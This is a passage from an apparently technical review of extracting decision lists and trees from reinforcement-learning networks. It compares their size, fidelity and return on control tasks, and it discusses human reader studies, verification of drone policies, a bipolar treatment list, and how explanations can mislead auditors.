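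On CartPole, the networks earned 489.8 on average. The nine-clause lists from the previous section had two bins per variable and earned only about 210. Lists with three bins had about 34 clauses and earned 473.3. Lists with 12 bins had about 120 clauses but earned only about 6 points more (479.6). The three-bin lists fell just short of the task's official threshold of 475, and the four-bin lists did worse, although according to the paper, lists with three or more bins pass it.

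Acrobot needed far fewer clauses. With two bins, lists of about 12 clauses returned −87.2, compared with −84.3 for the networks. With 12 bins, lists of about 85 clauses returned −84.7, indistinguishable from the networks' result. Mistakes do less harm in this task because the policy can correct a badly timed push on the next swing.

One of the short Acrobot lists begins as follows, with rounded cut-offs:

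1. If the second link's angular velocity is at least 0.15 and the first link's is below −0.02, apply positive torque.
2. Otherwise, if the first link's angular velocity is at least −0.02 and the second link's is below 0.15, apply negative torque.

These two clauses apply torque in the direction the second link is turning and against the rotation of the first (inner) link, although Garrido-Merchán describes the list as pushing the inner link in the direction it is already turning. The list's last clause never applies, because the clause before it has no condition.

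LunarLander was the hardest of the three tasks. The networks earned a return of 221. Lists fitted only to the states the networks visited crashed the lander at every grid size, with returns between −467 and −240, even though their fidelity rose as the grid became finer. With DAgger, which adds the states the list itself reaches, the return rose from −201 with about 20 clauses to 155 with about 300. Fidelity levelled off at about 78%. DAgger made little difference on Acrobot, where the pendulum can recover from mistakes.

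Garrido-Merchán attributes the remaining gap on LunarLander to its eight variables. With 12 bins per variable, the grid has about 430 million cells. The number of variables cannot be the only factor, because short lists did better on Acrobot, which has six variables, than on CartPole, which has four.

### Why the lists did worse than trees

On CartPole, the lists scored an average of 78.5 points lower than trees grown with CART, a standard tree-learning program, and 76.2 lower than trees from a version of VIPER. The lists did worse for all 15 networks. The averages cover the six grid sizes, and most of the difference comes from the coarser grids. No policy can score more than 500, so a tree can beat the 34-clause lists by at most 27 points and the 120-clause lists by at most 20. If the trees scored about 490, the nine-clause lists alone would account for 47 of the 78.5 points.

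On Acrobot, the lists scored 15.0 points below CART (95% interval for the difference: −28.2 to −11.7) and 14.0 below VIPER (−27.6 to −10.5). The paper says the list "matches" both, but it is clearly worse, since both intervals exclude zero and the lists did worse for every network.

This loss too seems to come from particular grids. With 2, 8 and 12 bins, the lists were within 3 points of the networks. If the trees also performed about as well as the networks, nearly all the loss must come from the lists with 3, 4 and 6 bins. The paper reports a dip at three bins and attributes it to badly placed cut-offs. An even number of bins puts a cut-off at the median. For the first link's angular velocity, the median is close to zero, where the link changes direction. A grid with three bins has no cut-off there, which may explain the dip, but this would not explain the similar dip on CartPole, which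 occurred at four bins.

Any of the winning trees could be rewritten as a list that chooses the same action in every state and so earns the same return. Garrido-Merchán's own analysis also shows that lists with long enough clauses can express every policy on the grid, including every tree that uses the grid's cut-offs. He nevertheless attributes the lists' deficit to the list format itself, calling it "representational". He argues that a list commits to one variable at a time and cannot share tests between clauses as a tree shares them between branches. But the clauses in the Acrobot list test two variables at once, and sharing tests affects only the length of the written policy.

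To test whether bad cut-offs were the cause, he replaced them with the ones a tree-learning program would choose. The lists' return fell by 47.6 points on CartPole and rose by 19.0 on Acrobot. The paper concludes that better cut-offs close none of the gap on average, but on Acrobot the gain exceeded the entire 15-point deficit.

This leaves the limit of three tests per clause and the greedy search as possible causes. The limit could matter because isolating one cell can take up to eight tests on CartPole and twelve on Acrobot. But a result in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (Ringer and Tokic, 2026) suggests that the limit is not the main problem on CartPole. The paper pruned a tree to six leaves while maintaining its performance. Written as a list, this tree has six clauses with at most two tests each, whereas the greedy search used 34 clauses to earn 473.

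The comparison is inexact because Ringer and Tokic used a different network and checked the return after each round of pruning, whereas Garrido-Merchán's search scored clauses only by their agreement with the network. But the tree shows that a short list can balance the pole, so the problem is more likely the search than the format.

### Clauses about relations

The conditions a clause can test often matter more than whether the policy is a list or a tree. Garrido-Merchán shows this with DoorKey, a grid task with a key and a locked door. He trained 15 networks on an 8-by-8 grid, extracted student policies on that grid, and tested the students on grids of other sizes without further training.

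The lists tested relations such as "the agent is facing the key" and "a path to the goal exists". Some trees tested the same kinds of relations, and others tested the row and column of each object. The table shows average returns and the median number of clauses or leaves.

| Policy | Size | 6 × 6 | 8 × 8 | 16 × 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neural network | 12,038 parameters | 0.950 | 0.966 | 0.978 |
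| list, relations | 9 clauses | 0.947 | 0.950 | 0.988 |
| CART tree, relations | 17 leaves | 0.948 | 0.968 | 0.968 |
| VIPER tree, relations | 14 leaves | 0.947 | 0.969 | 0.979 |
| CART tree, coordinates | 359 leaves | 0 | 0.612 | 0 |
| VIPER tree, coordinates | 387 leaves | 0 | 0.505 | 0 |

A test like "the agent's column is at least 5" refers to a different part of the room when the grid changes size, so the trees that used coordinates failed completely on the new grids. They also did much worse than the others on the original grid, although the paper says in places that they matched them there. To express "walk towards the key" in coordinates, a tree has to handle many combinations of positions separately.

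The trees that used relational tests transferred as well as the lists did, so the transfer comes from those tests and not from the list format. These trees also agreed with the network in about 98.7% of states on the original grid, compared with 90.7% for the lists.

As in KeyDoor, one of the relations relies on a built-in path search, which helps the students considerably, while the trees with coordinates had to learn navigation from examples. The experiment does not include students given the relative positions of objects but no path search, so it cannot separate the benefit of relations in general from that of the built-in search.

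### How far large trees can shrink

A tree with L leaves converts to a list of at most L clauses, so experiments with trees also indicate how long lists need to be. Ringer and Tokic extracted trees with up to 1,024 leaves for ten tasks. Most performed about as well as their teachers. On CartPole, for example, the tree scored 488 and its teacher 500, and on Acrobot the tree scored −86 and its teacher −84. In one version of LunarLander, the tree outscored its teacher, 233 to 149.

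The trees did much worse on two tasks that involve coordinating several joints. On HalfCheetah, where a simulated two-legged robot learns to run, the tree scored 5,023 and the network 8,898. On Walker2D, a walking task, the tree scored 1,815 and the network 3,917. Ringer and Tokic suggest that the limit on leaves is probably responsible. The fixed forces prescribed by each leaf may also contribute, because both tasks require several continuous forces at once.

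They then pruned the branches that the policy used least. After each batch of cuts, they ran the smaller tree and restored the branches if the return had dropped too far. In the version of LunarLander with continuous engine power, the network's return was about 262, and the trees' returns were as follows:

| Leaves | Return | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 | 95.5 |
| 654 | 219.0 | 125.5 |
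| 126 | 163.5 | 149.8 |
| 116 | 137.9 | 164.4 |
| 32 | 206.4 | 91.0 |
| 29 | 185.3 | 130.5 |

The return fell at first as the trees shrank, but trees with about 30 leaves then did better than trees with over 100. The returns varied so much that chance may explain part of this recovery. The procedure also keeps only trees that did well enough when tested, which tends to inflate their scores slightly.

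Even so, the smallest tree, with 29 leaves, retained about 70% of its teacher's return. In Garrido-Merchán's version of the task, which has simpler engine controls, a list needed about 300 clauses to retain the same share. A tree with 29 leaves can be written as a list of 29 clauses with at most four tests each. The task therefore does not seem to require hundreds of clauses, although it may require more than three tests per clause.

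Ringer and Tokic do not measure fidelity. Their pruning keeps whatever gives a high return, so a tree with 29 leaves might control the spacecraft acceptably and still choose a different action from the network in many cases.

A decision tree built to match a policy closely can have thousands of leaves. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) fits a tree to each agent's network, using 50 variables and 100,000 recorded decisions. The trees have about 1,800 leaves at a maximum depth of 15 and about 4,200 at a depth of 20. The trees test some variables more often than others, such as the distance to the nearest target, and the paper calls these most-tested variables an interpretable audit trail. A person is unlikely to read all 4,200 leaves, though a program can check them.

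### Conditions that follow the slant

One way to shorten a list that has to follow a slanted boundary is to allow slanted conditions. In the earlier example, the single clause "if speed plus slope is above 1, brake" replaces the staircase with no errors.

An engineer who knows the task can supply such a sum as an extra variable. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026) did this for a pole-balancing task with continuous forces, adding "pole urgency", the pole's angle plus a multiple of its angular velocity. A pole that leans right but is swinging back is less urgent than one that leans right and is still falling, and a single cut-off on the new variable captures this difference. With this variable, a tree of depth 7 balanced the pole for the full 1,000 steps in all 50 test episodes. They did not report results for a tree of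 the same depth without the variable, so their results do not show how many leaves it saved.

The network applied smoothly varying forces, while the tree switched rapidly between fixed ones and kept the pole swinging from side to side. The return in this task does not fully reflect this loss, but it could wear out the motor in a real machine. The paper also reports that the pole swings by about 0.5 radians while staying within a failure limit of 0.21, so at least one of these figures must be wrong.

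Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues (2026), in *ORCAID*, have the algorithm find the slanted conditions itself. It grows a tree whose tests compare weighted sums of variables with cut-offs, and fits a linear formula for the action in each leaf. It then merges neighbouring leaves that can share a formula. For Mountain Car, in which a weak engine has to rock a car out of a valley, the result has two rules, where x is the car's position and v its velocity, both rescaled:

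1. If any of three slanted conditions holds, accelerate by 0.8x + 0.4.
2. Otherwise, accelerate by 0.6x − 0.5v − 0.9.

These two rules performed as well as the network. Written without "or", they would form a list of four clauses. In an earlier experiment, Dahlin and colleagues found that ordinary trees needed a depth of at least 7 to match their network on a version of Mountain Car with three fixed actions.

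Lopez-Miguel and colleagues tested the method on nine tasks with up to 17 variables. Its models earned at least as much reward as ordinary trees and were usually much smaller, where size counts every test and coefficient. The exception on size was HalfCheetah, where the ordinary tree performed far worse. Cubist, a competing method that combines single-variable conditions with linear formulas, performed about as well in most tasks, but its models were always larger.

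A small model of this kind may still be hard to follow. To apply an ordinary clause, a reader compares one or two measurements with cut-offs. For a slanted condition, the reader may have to multiply several measurements by different weights and add the results, and then do another calculation to get the action. Only tests with people can show how many clauses, and what kinds, they can follow.

A comparison with logistic regression also suggests that slanted boundaries matter in LunarLander. Logistic regression scores each action by a weighted sum of the variables, so the boundaries between actions are slanted planes. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) fitted decision trees and logistic regressions to networks trained in three different ways. The regression retained 99.1% of one network's return, compared with 81.8% for the tree. For a second network, the tree did better, with 55.0% against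 44.9%.

The tree agreed with the third network in 78.0% of states but earned only 45.6% of the network's return. The regression agreed in 73.0% of states and earned 198.4% of the network's return, more than four times as much as the tree. In Garrido-Merchán's experiment, lists with almost the same fidelity as this tree kept about 70% of their teachers' return.

Qian and colleagues also extracted trees from networks that play two Atari games. The trees earned between 98.9% and 102.7% of the networks' return on RoadRunner and almost exactly the same return as the networks on Ms. Pac-Man, excluding networks that always chose the same action. But the trees test 16 unnamed outputs of another neural network that processes the screen. A condition such as "feature 13 is at most 0.81" is short, but a player can't learn anything about ghosts or pellets from it. A count of clauses leaves out the complexity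 of the features, as it does the path search in DoorKey.

### Size, fidelity and return compared

The table gives approximate sizes and returns, with a dash where the study does not report a figure. Returns are directly comparable only between students of the same teachers.

| Task and source | Student | Size | Fidelity | Student's return | Teacher's return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, Garrido-Merchán | list | 9 clauses | 90% | 210 | 490 |
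| | list | 34 clauses | – | 473 | 490 |
| | list | 120 clauses | over 95% | 480 | 490 |
| CartPole, Ringer and Tokic | tree | up to 1,024 leaves | – | 488 | 500 |
| Acrobot, Garrido-Merchán | list | 12 clauses | – | −87.2 | −84.3 |
| | list | 85 clauses | over 95% | −84.7 | −84.3 |
| LunarLander, Garrido-Merchán | list | 300 clauses | 78% | 155 | 221 |
| LunarLander, continuous, Ringer and Tokic | tree | 1,024 leaves | – | 236 | 262 |
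| | tree | 29 leaves | – | 185 | 262 |
| LunarLander, third network, Qian and colleagues | tree | – | 78% | 46% of teacher's | 100% |
| | logistic regression | 36 coefficients | 73% | 198% of teacher's | 100% |
| DoorKey, 8 × 8, Garrido-Merchán | list, relations | 9 clauses | 91% | 0.950 | 0.966 |
| | CART tree, relations | 17 leaves | 99% | 0.968 | 0.966 |
| | CART tree, coordinates | 359 leaves | – | 0.612 | 0.966 |
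| HalfCheetah, Ringer and Tokic | tree | up to 1,024 leaves | – | 5,023 | 8,898 |

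## Whether experts can read and check a list

How short a list has to be depends on what its reader wants to do with it. A reviewer may want to:

- predict the action for a given case;
- say in which cases the list takes a given action;
- find a clause that is wrong;
- confirm that the list never takes a forbidden action.

An invented list for a warehouse vehicle shows how these tasks differ:

1. If the battery is below 10%, stop.
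2. Otherwise, if a person is within 2 metres and the speed is above 1 metre per second, brake.
3. Otherwise, if the way ahead is clear, accelerate.
4. Otherwise, turn.

To predict the action, a reader reads down the list until a clause applies, so the work grows at most in proportion to the number of clauses.

Working out when the vehicle accelerates takes more thought. The way ahead must be clear, the battery must be at 10% or more, and either nobody is within 2 metres or the speed is at most 1. The "and" in clause 2 has become an "or" because a clause fails if any of its tests fails. Each earlier clause with two tests adds another such choice. If a seventh clause has six of these above it, there are 2⁶ = 64 ways to pick one failed test from each. A full description has to allow for all of them, although some may be impossible if the clauses share variables.

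Suppose the vehicle must never accelerate within 2 metres of a person. Clauses 2 and 3 each look sensible, but together they break this rule when someone stands beside a slow vehicle and the way ahead is clear, because clause 2 does not apply and clause 3 makes the vehicle accelerate. A reviewer who checked one clause at a time could easily miss this. Repairs can go wrong for the same reason. If an engineer deleted clause 1, vehicles with low batteries would pass to the later clauses, which might make them accelerate.

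### Experiments with readers

*Interpretable Decision Sets* (Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec, 2016) avoids unwritten exceptions by using unordered sets of independent if-then rules. In its user study, people answered questions about when a model makes a given prediction, and also described this in their own words. They were faster and more accurate with unordered sets than with ordered lists. Working out when a model makes a given prediction is the second of the four tasks, the one where order causes the most trouble. But two rules in an unordered set can apply to the same case and disagree, so the designer needs a way to choose between them.

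Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, measured how the length and complexity of unordered rule sets affect readers. They recruited 900 people online, 150 for each of six experiments, and analysed the 367 who passed a set of practice questions and did not take unusually long. The rules described the food preferences or medical treatments of imaginary aliens, so nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Participants answered three types of question:

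- What should the alien receive?
- Does a suggested item fit the rules?
- If one fact about the alien changed, would the answer to the second question change?

The experiments on length used sets of 2, 5 or 10 lines. Other experiments varied how many new concepts the rules defined and how often they repeated the same conditions. The table shows how much longer participants took to reach a correct answer.

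| Change | Food: extra seconds | Medicine: extra seconds |
|---|---|---|
| one more line | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| one more term in a rule's output | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| one more defined concept | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| a what-if question instead of a prediction | 13.7 | 21.0 |

The first, second and fourth rows come from the experiments on length. After correction for multiple tests, the number of lines had a significant effect in only one of the two settings. According to the text of the paper, that setting was food, but the table of p-values suggests it was medicine.

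Longer sets slowed people down but did not make them noticeably less accurate. Question type did affect accuracy. According to the regression, someone with a 95% chance of making a correct prediction would have about an 80% chance of answering a what-if question correctly. What-if questions had two possible answers, so guessing would be right half the time.

New concepts slowed participants more than extra lines did, and participants were slower when a concept was defined separately than when it was written out in full each time. The relational tests in the previous section, such as "a path to the key exists", may therefore slow readers, because they shorten a list by adding concepts. The slowdown may be smaller for experts who already know the concepts. Lage and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Hayete and Bienkowska in which people preferred trees that test one variable at a time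 to trees that combine variables in a single test.

Auditing a decision list is probably harder than these experiments suggest. The longest set had ten lines, and the analysis excluded people who could not do the practice questions. The rules had no order, so participants never had to work out which cases an earlier clause had already covered. Nobody had to find a wrong rule or confirm that something could never happen. If each line kept adding a second, working out one prediction from the 300-clause list for LunarLander would take about five minutes.

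People's preferences are weaker evidence. In *Human-Centered design requirements for clinical decision support in cardiac surgery perfusion*, participants preferred decision trees to explanations based on probabilities or what-if cases. The designers then coloured the tree's path for the current patient. They caution that further research is needed on whether trees improve understanding or clinical performance. Al-Tamari and Kadour's display for their pole-balancing tree similarly highlights the active path while the simulation runs. Highlighting helps people follow one decision, but it does not show what the tree would do in other cases.

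### The reason for a single decision

Clinicians may also ask why a list chose a particular treatment for a patient. Reading the clause that applied can give a misleading answer. The following medical list is invented, but it has the same structure as an example by Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2021), in *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists*:

1. If the patient is over 60 and has high blood pressure, withhold the drug.
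2. Otherwise, if kidney function is normal, give the drug.
3. Otherwise, withhold the drug.

Clause 1 withholds the drug from a 70-year-old with high blood pressure and poor kidney function. The doctor might conclude that the patient could have the drug once their blood pressure came down. But clause 3 would still withhold it, because poor kidney function alone is enough.

Ignatiev and Marques-Silva define a minimal reason as a set of facts that guarantees the decision whatever the other facts are, but would no longer do so if any fact were removed from the set. This patient's decision has two minimal reasons: age together with blood pressure, and kidney function alone. Changing the decision would require normal kidney function and either lower blood pressure or a lower age.

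A clause can also test facts that make no difference. In an example from *No silver bullet*, the clause that applies tests five variables, although two of them guarantee the outcome. To see that the other three are irrelevant, a reader has to combine four clauses, because the neighbouring clauses give the same output when one of those three differs. Lists converted from trees are especially prone to this problem. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva copy every path of one tree into an eight-clause list, in which one clause has four tests where two would be enough. The same policy can be written in three clauses: if x₁ and x₂ are true, output 1; otherwise, if x₃ and x₄ are true, output 1; otherwise, output 0.

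#### How hard the problem is for a computer

Ignatiev and Marques-Silva prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether a list can ever produce a given output. No known algorithm solves every such problem efficiently. Their proof turns a well-known hard problem into a question about a list. The problem gives a set of requirements such as "x₁ is true, or x₂ is false, or x₃ is true" and asks whether anything can satisfy them all. For each requirement, they write a clause that outputs 0 when the requirement is broken:

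- if x₁ is false, x₂ is true and x₃ is false, output 0.

The default clause outputs 1, so the list can output 1 only if some case satisfies every requirement. A method that could always decide quickly whether the default is reachable would therefore also solve the original problem quickly.

They also compare lists with trees and unordered sets.

| Question | Tree | Unordered set | List |
|---|---|---|---|
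| Can this output ever occur? | easy | easy | hard |
| What is a minimal reason for this decision? | easy | hard | hard |

"Easy" here means that the time grows at most as a fixed power of the model's size. The difficulty is related to how compact lists are. A list of 11 clauses can require a tree with more than a thousand leaves, as the previous section showed, so an algorithm that is fast for trees may still be slow if the list must first be converted to a tree.

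The hardness proof needs clauses with at least three tests. Zhang and colleagues allow at most two per clause to help clinicians, and this limit also makes both questions easy for a computer to answer. Each requirement that an earlier clause must fail then involves at most two tests, and a standard algorithm can check a set of such requirements in time proportional to its length. To find a minimal reason, a program can start with all the facts about a patient and remove them one at a time, putting a fact back if, without it, a clause with a different treatment could apply.

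In practice, a solver can usually handle even lists with longer clauses. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva used the rule-learning program CN2 to fit 360 lists, each with between 6 and 2,055 rules, to data from 72 sources. On a laptop, their solver found every minimal reason for every case in the data in less than 30 minutes per list. They left out newer methods such as CORELS because the resulting lists were too short to be an interesting test.

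Most cases had only one minimal reason, but these reasons averaged up to 15.8 facts on some data sets. The smallest sets of facts whose change could alter the decision were much smaller, averaging at most 2.8 facts. A solver could therefore give short answers to what-if questions, the type of question that Lage and colleagues' participants found hardest.

### Checking a stated property by machine

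A solver can check the warehouse list in the same way. The engineer states the forbidden combination, "a person is within 2 metres and the vehicle accelerates", and the solver searches for a case that produces it. It might return a case where the vehicle has a half-full battery and is moving at 0.5 metres per second, with a person 1 metre to the side and a clear way ahead. The engineer then decides whether this can happen in the warehouse and how to fix it. If the solver finds no case, the list never produces the forbidden combination, but it might still lead to dangerous behaviour that nobody thought to describe.

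The engineer can do that check with the list alone. To find out whether the vehicle will ever hit someone, they also need a model of how the vehicle and the people move, because a collision can result from many decisions in a row.

*Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* attempts this second kind of check for simulated drones. Five drones move on a 20-by-20 grid, exchange messages and try to capture three targets within 200 steps. Each drone has a tree with about 1,800 tests, extracted from its network. The check for collisions works as follows:

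1. A program translates the trees into the input language of PRISM, a tool that calculates the probability of events in a random process.
2. The model gives the drones random starting positions. At each leaf, it occasionally replaces the tree's action with another one, to reflect how often the network disagreed with that leaf.
3. PRISM calculates the probability of a collision for each of the ten pairs of drones.
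4. The program adds the ten probabilities. The chance of any collision cannot exceed this sum.

The trees met 16 of the 18 requirements that the investigators had set, including all five about safety. Some of the results were:

| Property | Calculated probability | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| two drones collide | 0.3% | at most 1% |
| a drone crosses the boundary | 2.1% | at most 5% |
| the drones always keep a minimum distance | 97.2% | at least 95% |
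| they capture all three targets in time | 43.8% | at least 50% |
| they take on different roles | 68.8% | at least 75% |

The calculation took 52 minutes for five drones and nearly four hours for seven.

But these figures are not guarantees even for the trees, and whether they apply to the original networks is a separate question. The behaviour of each pair of drones depends on messages from the other drones, and the model represents those other drones with statistics from 1,000 recorded runs. The paper estimates that this could add an error of 0.08 percentage points per pair. Seven drones form 21 pairs, so the worst-case error is 21 × 0.08 = 1.68 percentage points. The paper says this leaves the total well below the 1% limit, but the error alone exceeds that limit.

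For human auditors, the paper suggests extracting small parts of 8 to 15 tests from each tree by tracing the paths to leaves where collisions are likely. This suits trees because a path contains all the conditions for reaching its leaf, whereas a clause taken out of a list would also need the clauses above it. The extracts would not help an auditor find dangers the machine had not already located.

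### Auditing the bipolar disorder list

The first-stage list that Zhang and colleagues estimated for bipolar depression is short enough to check by hand. Its three clauses use only race and a depression score, SUM-D, so a small table can show the whole policy. The patient numbers are rough estimates based on the assumption that scores are normally distributed and unrelated to race. They were calculated from the mean score (7.47), standard deviation (2.30) and share of non-white patients (9.6%) that Wu and colleagues report for the 365 people in this part of the trial.

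| SUM-D at the start | White patients | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| above 8.625 | bupropion (about 102) | bupropion (about 11) |
| above 4.875, up to 8.625 | placebo (about 185) | placebo (about 20) |
| at most 4.875 | placebo (about 43) | paroxetine (about 5) |

Under the first clause, patients with the most severe depression get bupropion. A psychiatrist might find this plausible, since these patients have the most room to improve, but may want to know why they get bupropion rather than paroxetine. The clause covers nearly a third of the patients, so there is at least enough data to examine it.

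The second clause gives paroxetine to patients with low scores who are not white. Two patients with the same low score, age and history could receive different treatments because of their race. Zhang and colleagues repeat this recommendation when they interpret the list, but they offer no medical reason for it.

The data provide very little support for the clause. It applies to about five people, of whom only one or two would have received paroxetine, because the trial assigned that drug to a quarter of patients. The number in the analysis may have been even smaller, since Zhang and colleagues excluded patients with incomplete data. Their regression also uses data from patients with somewhat different scores, but only about 35 patients in total were non-white. The supplement codes race as 1 for white and 0 for everyone else, so the clause treats several different groups as one. Race could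 also be a proxy for something else, such as income or medical insurance. Wu and colleagues considered both, but neither is in Zhang and colleagues' data.

The list's recommendations also change oddly with a patient's score. The same non-white patient would receive paroxetine with a score of 4, no antidepressant with a score of 7 and bupropion with a score of 9. It is hard to see why an antidepressant would help people with mild and severe symptoms but not those in between. A reader can see this pattern only by combining all three clauses.

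The default clause covers about two-thirds of the patients, although it looks harmless. On this evidence, a reviewer should delete the second clause. Its five or so patients would move to the default, and everyone else's treatment would stay the same. The list would then have a single cut-off and no condition on race.

A reviewer who had only the paper's main text might be surprised to see race in the list. The main text includes marital status among the first-stage variables and does not mention race, while the supplement includes race and leaves out marital status.

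#### What the list leaves out

A reviewer cannot tell from reading the clauses whether an important variable is missing. Wu and colleagues' rule for the same decision uses neither race nor the depression score. It assigns no antidepressant to patients whose depression followed a manic or hypomanic episode (a period of abnormally raised mood). For the remaining patients, it assigns bupropion to older ones and paroxetine to younger ones.

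For a patient with a SUM-D of 10 whose depression followed a manic episode, Zhang and colleagues' list prescribes bupropion, while Wu and colleagues' rule prescribes no antidepressant. Psychiatrists worry that antidepressants can trigger mania, so many would want to know why the list omits previous episodes. The search included the type of previous episode among its available variables, but a reader can't tell that from the finished list.

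The other rule is not necessarily better. Its first-stage regression has six terms that let a drug's effect depend on age or the previous episode. The 90% confidence interval excludes zero for only one of them, paroxetine after a manic or hypomanic episode.

### What expert review can find

*Interpreting Predictive Models for Human-in-the-Loop Analytics* gives the usual argument for readable models, that experts can find errors or bias by checking whether a model follows their own reasoning. This check works best when the experts have reliable knowledge that does not come from the same data. It is much less useful for a rule that is supposed to reveal something new.

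Wu and colleagues, whose team included a member of a psychiatry department, compared their rule with existing medical knowledge. Expert guidelines already advised against antidepressants for some patients with symptoms or a history of mania, but mainly based on clinical experience, and they did not cover a manic episode immediately before the depression. There were no reliable data on whether bupropion or paroxetine works better for older or younger patients with bipolar disorder, or on the team's second-stage rule, which chooses between the drugs partly by mood elevation. The team could therefore neither confirm nor rule out most of the regime, and treated it as a set of hypotheses for further study.

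Engineers can often test an explanation more directly. When the automatic check found that the drones had failed the requirement to take on different roles, the investigators looked for the cause in the tests that the trees used for the relevant decisions. The most common tests were of the distance to the nearest target and the number of drones within communication range, and none referred to an assigned role. The investigators concluded that the drones were specialising opportunistically, and suggested adding an assigned target as a variable and retraining the networks. Retraining would test their explanation, whereas Wu and colleagues would need new patient data to test theirs.

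Experts may also trust a rule because it comes with an explanation. Lage and colleagues cite a study of clinical decision support by Bussone and others, in which very detailed explanations increased trust but also led people to rely too much on the system. Asking experts to predict the list's action for some difficult cases before they see the answers tests their understanding better than asking them to read and approve the list. For a treatment regime, the reviewer should also see how many patients each clause covers and how many of them received each treatment. Those figures would make the clause on race hard to approve.

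## What approval of the list shows about the network

If an approved list replaces the network, the expert has checked the policy that will run. The network's faults then matter only if the list reproduces them. The list's own return still has to be measured, because high fidelity to the network does not guarantee a high return.

If the network still chooses the actions and the list only describes it, the expert's approval covers only the states in which the list and the network choose the same action. Nobody has reviewed what the network does in the other states.

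### A dangerous network that passes its audit

Suppose a network drives a warehouse vehicle, and a list agrees with it in 98% of the states it visits. In another 0.5%, the network accelerates although a person is within 2 metres, while the list brakes. An expert finds nothing wrong with the list, and a solver confirms that it never accelerates near a person. Both are right about the list, so the audit passes. But the network still drives the vehicle, and if it makes 10,000 decisions a day, it will accelerate near someone about 50 times a day.

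In general, if the list takes a forbidden action in a share q of the network's states and its fidelity is f, the network takes that action in a share between

q − (1 − f) and q + (1 − f).

Here q is 0 and f is 0.98, so the audit shows only that the network accelerates near people in at most 2% of states, or at most 200 times a day. Ruling out a rate of 0.5% would require fidelity above 99.5%, and ruling out a rate of one in a million would require fidelity above 99.9999%.

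A clause that looks wrong is more informative than one that looks right. The engineer can give the network a state that the clause covers and check whether it takes the action the clause specifies. If it does, the fault is real, regardless of the list's overall fidelity. Reading a list is therefore much better for finding faults in a network than for showing that it has none.

The drones in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* are a real example of this problem. The trees agreed with the networks in 97.9% of decisions, and an episode lasts up to 200 steps. The paper proves that the networks' probability of an accident can exceed the trees' by at most the number of steps times the disagreement rate. The trees' collision rate is 0.3%, so the limit for the networks is 0.3% + 200 × 2.1%, or about 420%, which rules out no collision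 rate. Guaranteeing a rate below 1% would require the trees to disagree with the networks in at most one in about 28,600 decisions. Even that would be too many disagreements, because five drones each make a decision at every step and the formula counts only one.

The investigators therefore also tested the original networks in 10,000 simulated episodes.

| Property | Trees, calculated | Networks, tested |
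|---|---|---|
| two drones collide | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| a drone crosses the boundary | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| the drones always keep a minimum distance | 97.2% | 97.8% |
| they capture all three targets in time | 43.8% | 48.2% |

The paper reports the safety differences as within the margins of error, but each is larger than its margin. The trees and networks therefore behave slightly differently, but not differently enough to change any verdict. The evidence about the networks comes from the episodes they flew and doesn't depend on the trees. Their collision rate in those episodes was 0.2%, well below the 1% limit even with the margin of error of 0.09 percentage points.

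### Why rare behaviour disappears first

A short list is especially likely to leave out a fault like the vehicle's. The CORELS algorithm, by Angelino and colleagues, adds a penalty λ for each clause. They prove that every clause before the default in the best list must catch at least a share λ of the data. Deleting a clause lowers the total penalty by λ and, at worst, makes the list misclassify every case the clause caught. Deleting a clause that catches less than λ of the data therefore always improves the score.

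With λ = 0.01, the best list cannot contain a clause that applies only to the 0.5% of states in which the vehicle endangers people. Other searches also favour broad clauses. Zhang and colleagues give each clause a bonus for the share of patients it covers, and Garrido-Merchán multiplies a clause's precision by its coverage. A network has usually trained least on rare states, so the behaviour that a short list omits may be what most needs review.

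Editing a list to raise its return removes faults from the list, even common ones. Suppose the extracted list contained the clause "if a person is ahead and the aisle is narrow, accelerate". Collisions lower the return, so the search would delete the clause, and the expert would never see the line describing the danger. Garrido-Merchán describes an edited KeyDoor list as "a repaired program rather than a faithful clone".

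### Explanations that mislead experts

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, tested whether accurate-looking rules could persuade people to trust a model they would otherwise reject. They used records of about 32,000 defendants released on bail, with 37 variables for each. They first asked 47 law students with some knowledge of bail decisions which variables a model should use and which it should leave out. The students most often chose to leave out race and gender, and to include previous time in jail and previous failures to appear in court.

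Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that did the opposite, using race and gender and ignoring the jail and court history. They built it as a set of if-then rules so that some of the students could read it, and it predicted correctly for 83% of the defendants in the test data. They also produced three explanations of the model, each a rule set that could use different variables. They showed 41 of the students either the model or one explanation, and asked whether they would trust the underlying model enough to deploy it.

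| What the students saw | Race and gender | Jail and court history | Fidelity | Would deploy the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the model itself | used | not used | 100% | 9.1% |
| an explanation | used | used | 98.9% | 10% |
| an explanation | not used | not used | 97.3% | 70% |
| an explanation | not used | used | 98.2% | 88% |

Only about ten students saw each version, so the percentages are rough, but chance is very unlikely to explain a difference between 9% and 88%. The instructions warned the students that the explanations showed correlations, not causes. The reasons the students gave mostly concerned whether race and gender appeared in the explanations.

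The explanations could leave out race because other variables carry similar information. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that this can happen even with perfect fidelity. In their proof, two variables are always equal. The model uses the one that people object to and the explanation uses the other, so the model and explanation make identical predictions for everyone in the data. Their predictions would differ only if the variables were no longer equal. For example, a list based on postcode could match a model based on race in a segregated city but fail to match it in a mixed one.

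The students probably misjudged the explanations as well as the model. A rule set that makes the same prediction as a discriminatory model for 98% of defendants is likely to treat racial groups almost as unequally, although it never mentions race. An expert could discover this by comparing the rule set's predictions for different groups, but not by checking whether its clauses mention race.

Unlike most researchers, Lakkaraju and Bastani set out to mislead. But researchers often choose by hand which conditions a list can use, so they could accidentally hide a variable, and a company seeking approval has a reason to choose conditions that make its model look good. The remaining six students explored the model interactively and could ask questions such as how it treated defendants of different races. Only one trusted it. Six people are too few for a reliable estimate, but the result suggests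 that experts should be able to ask their own questions as well as read a finished list.

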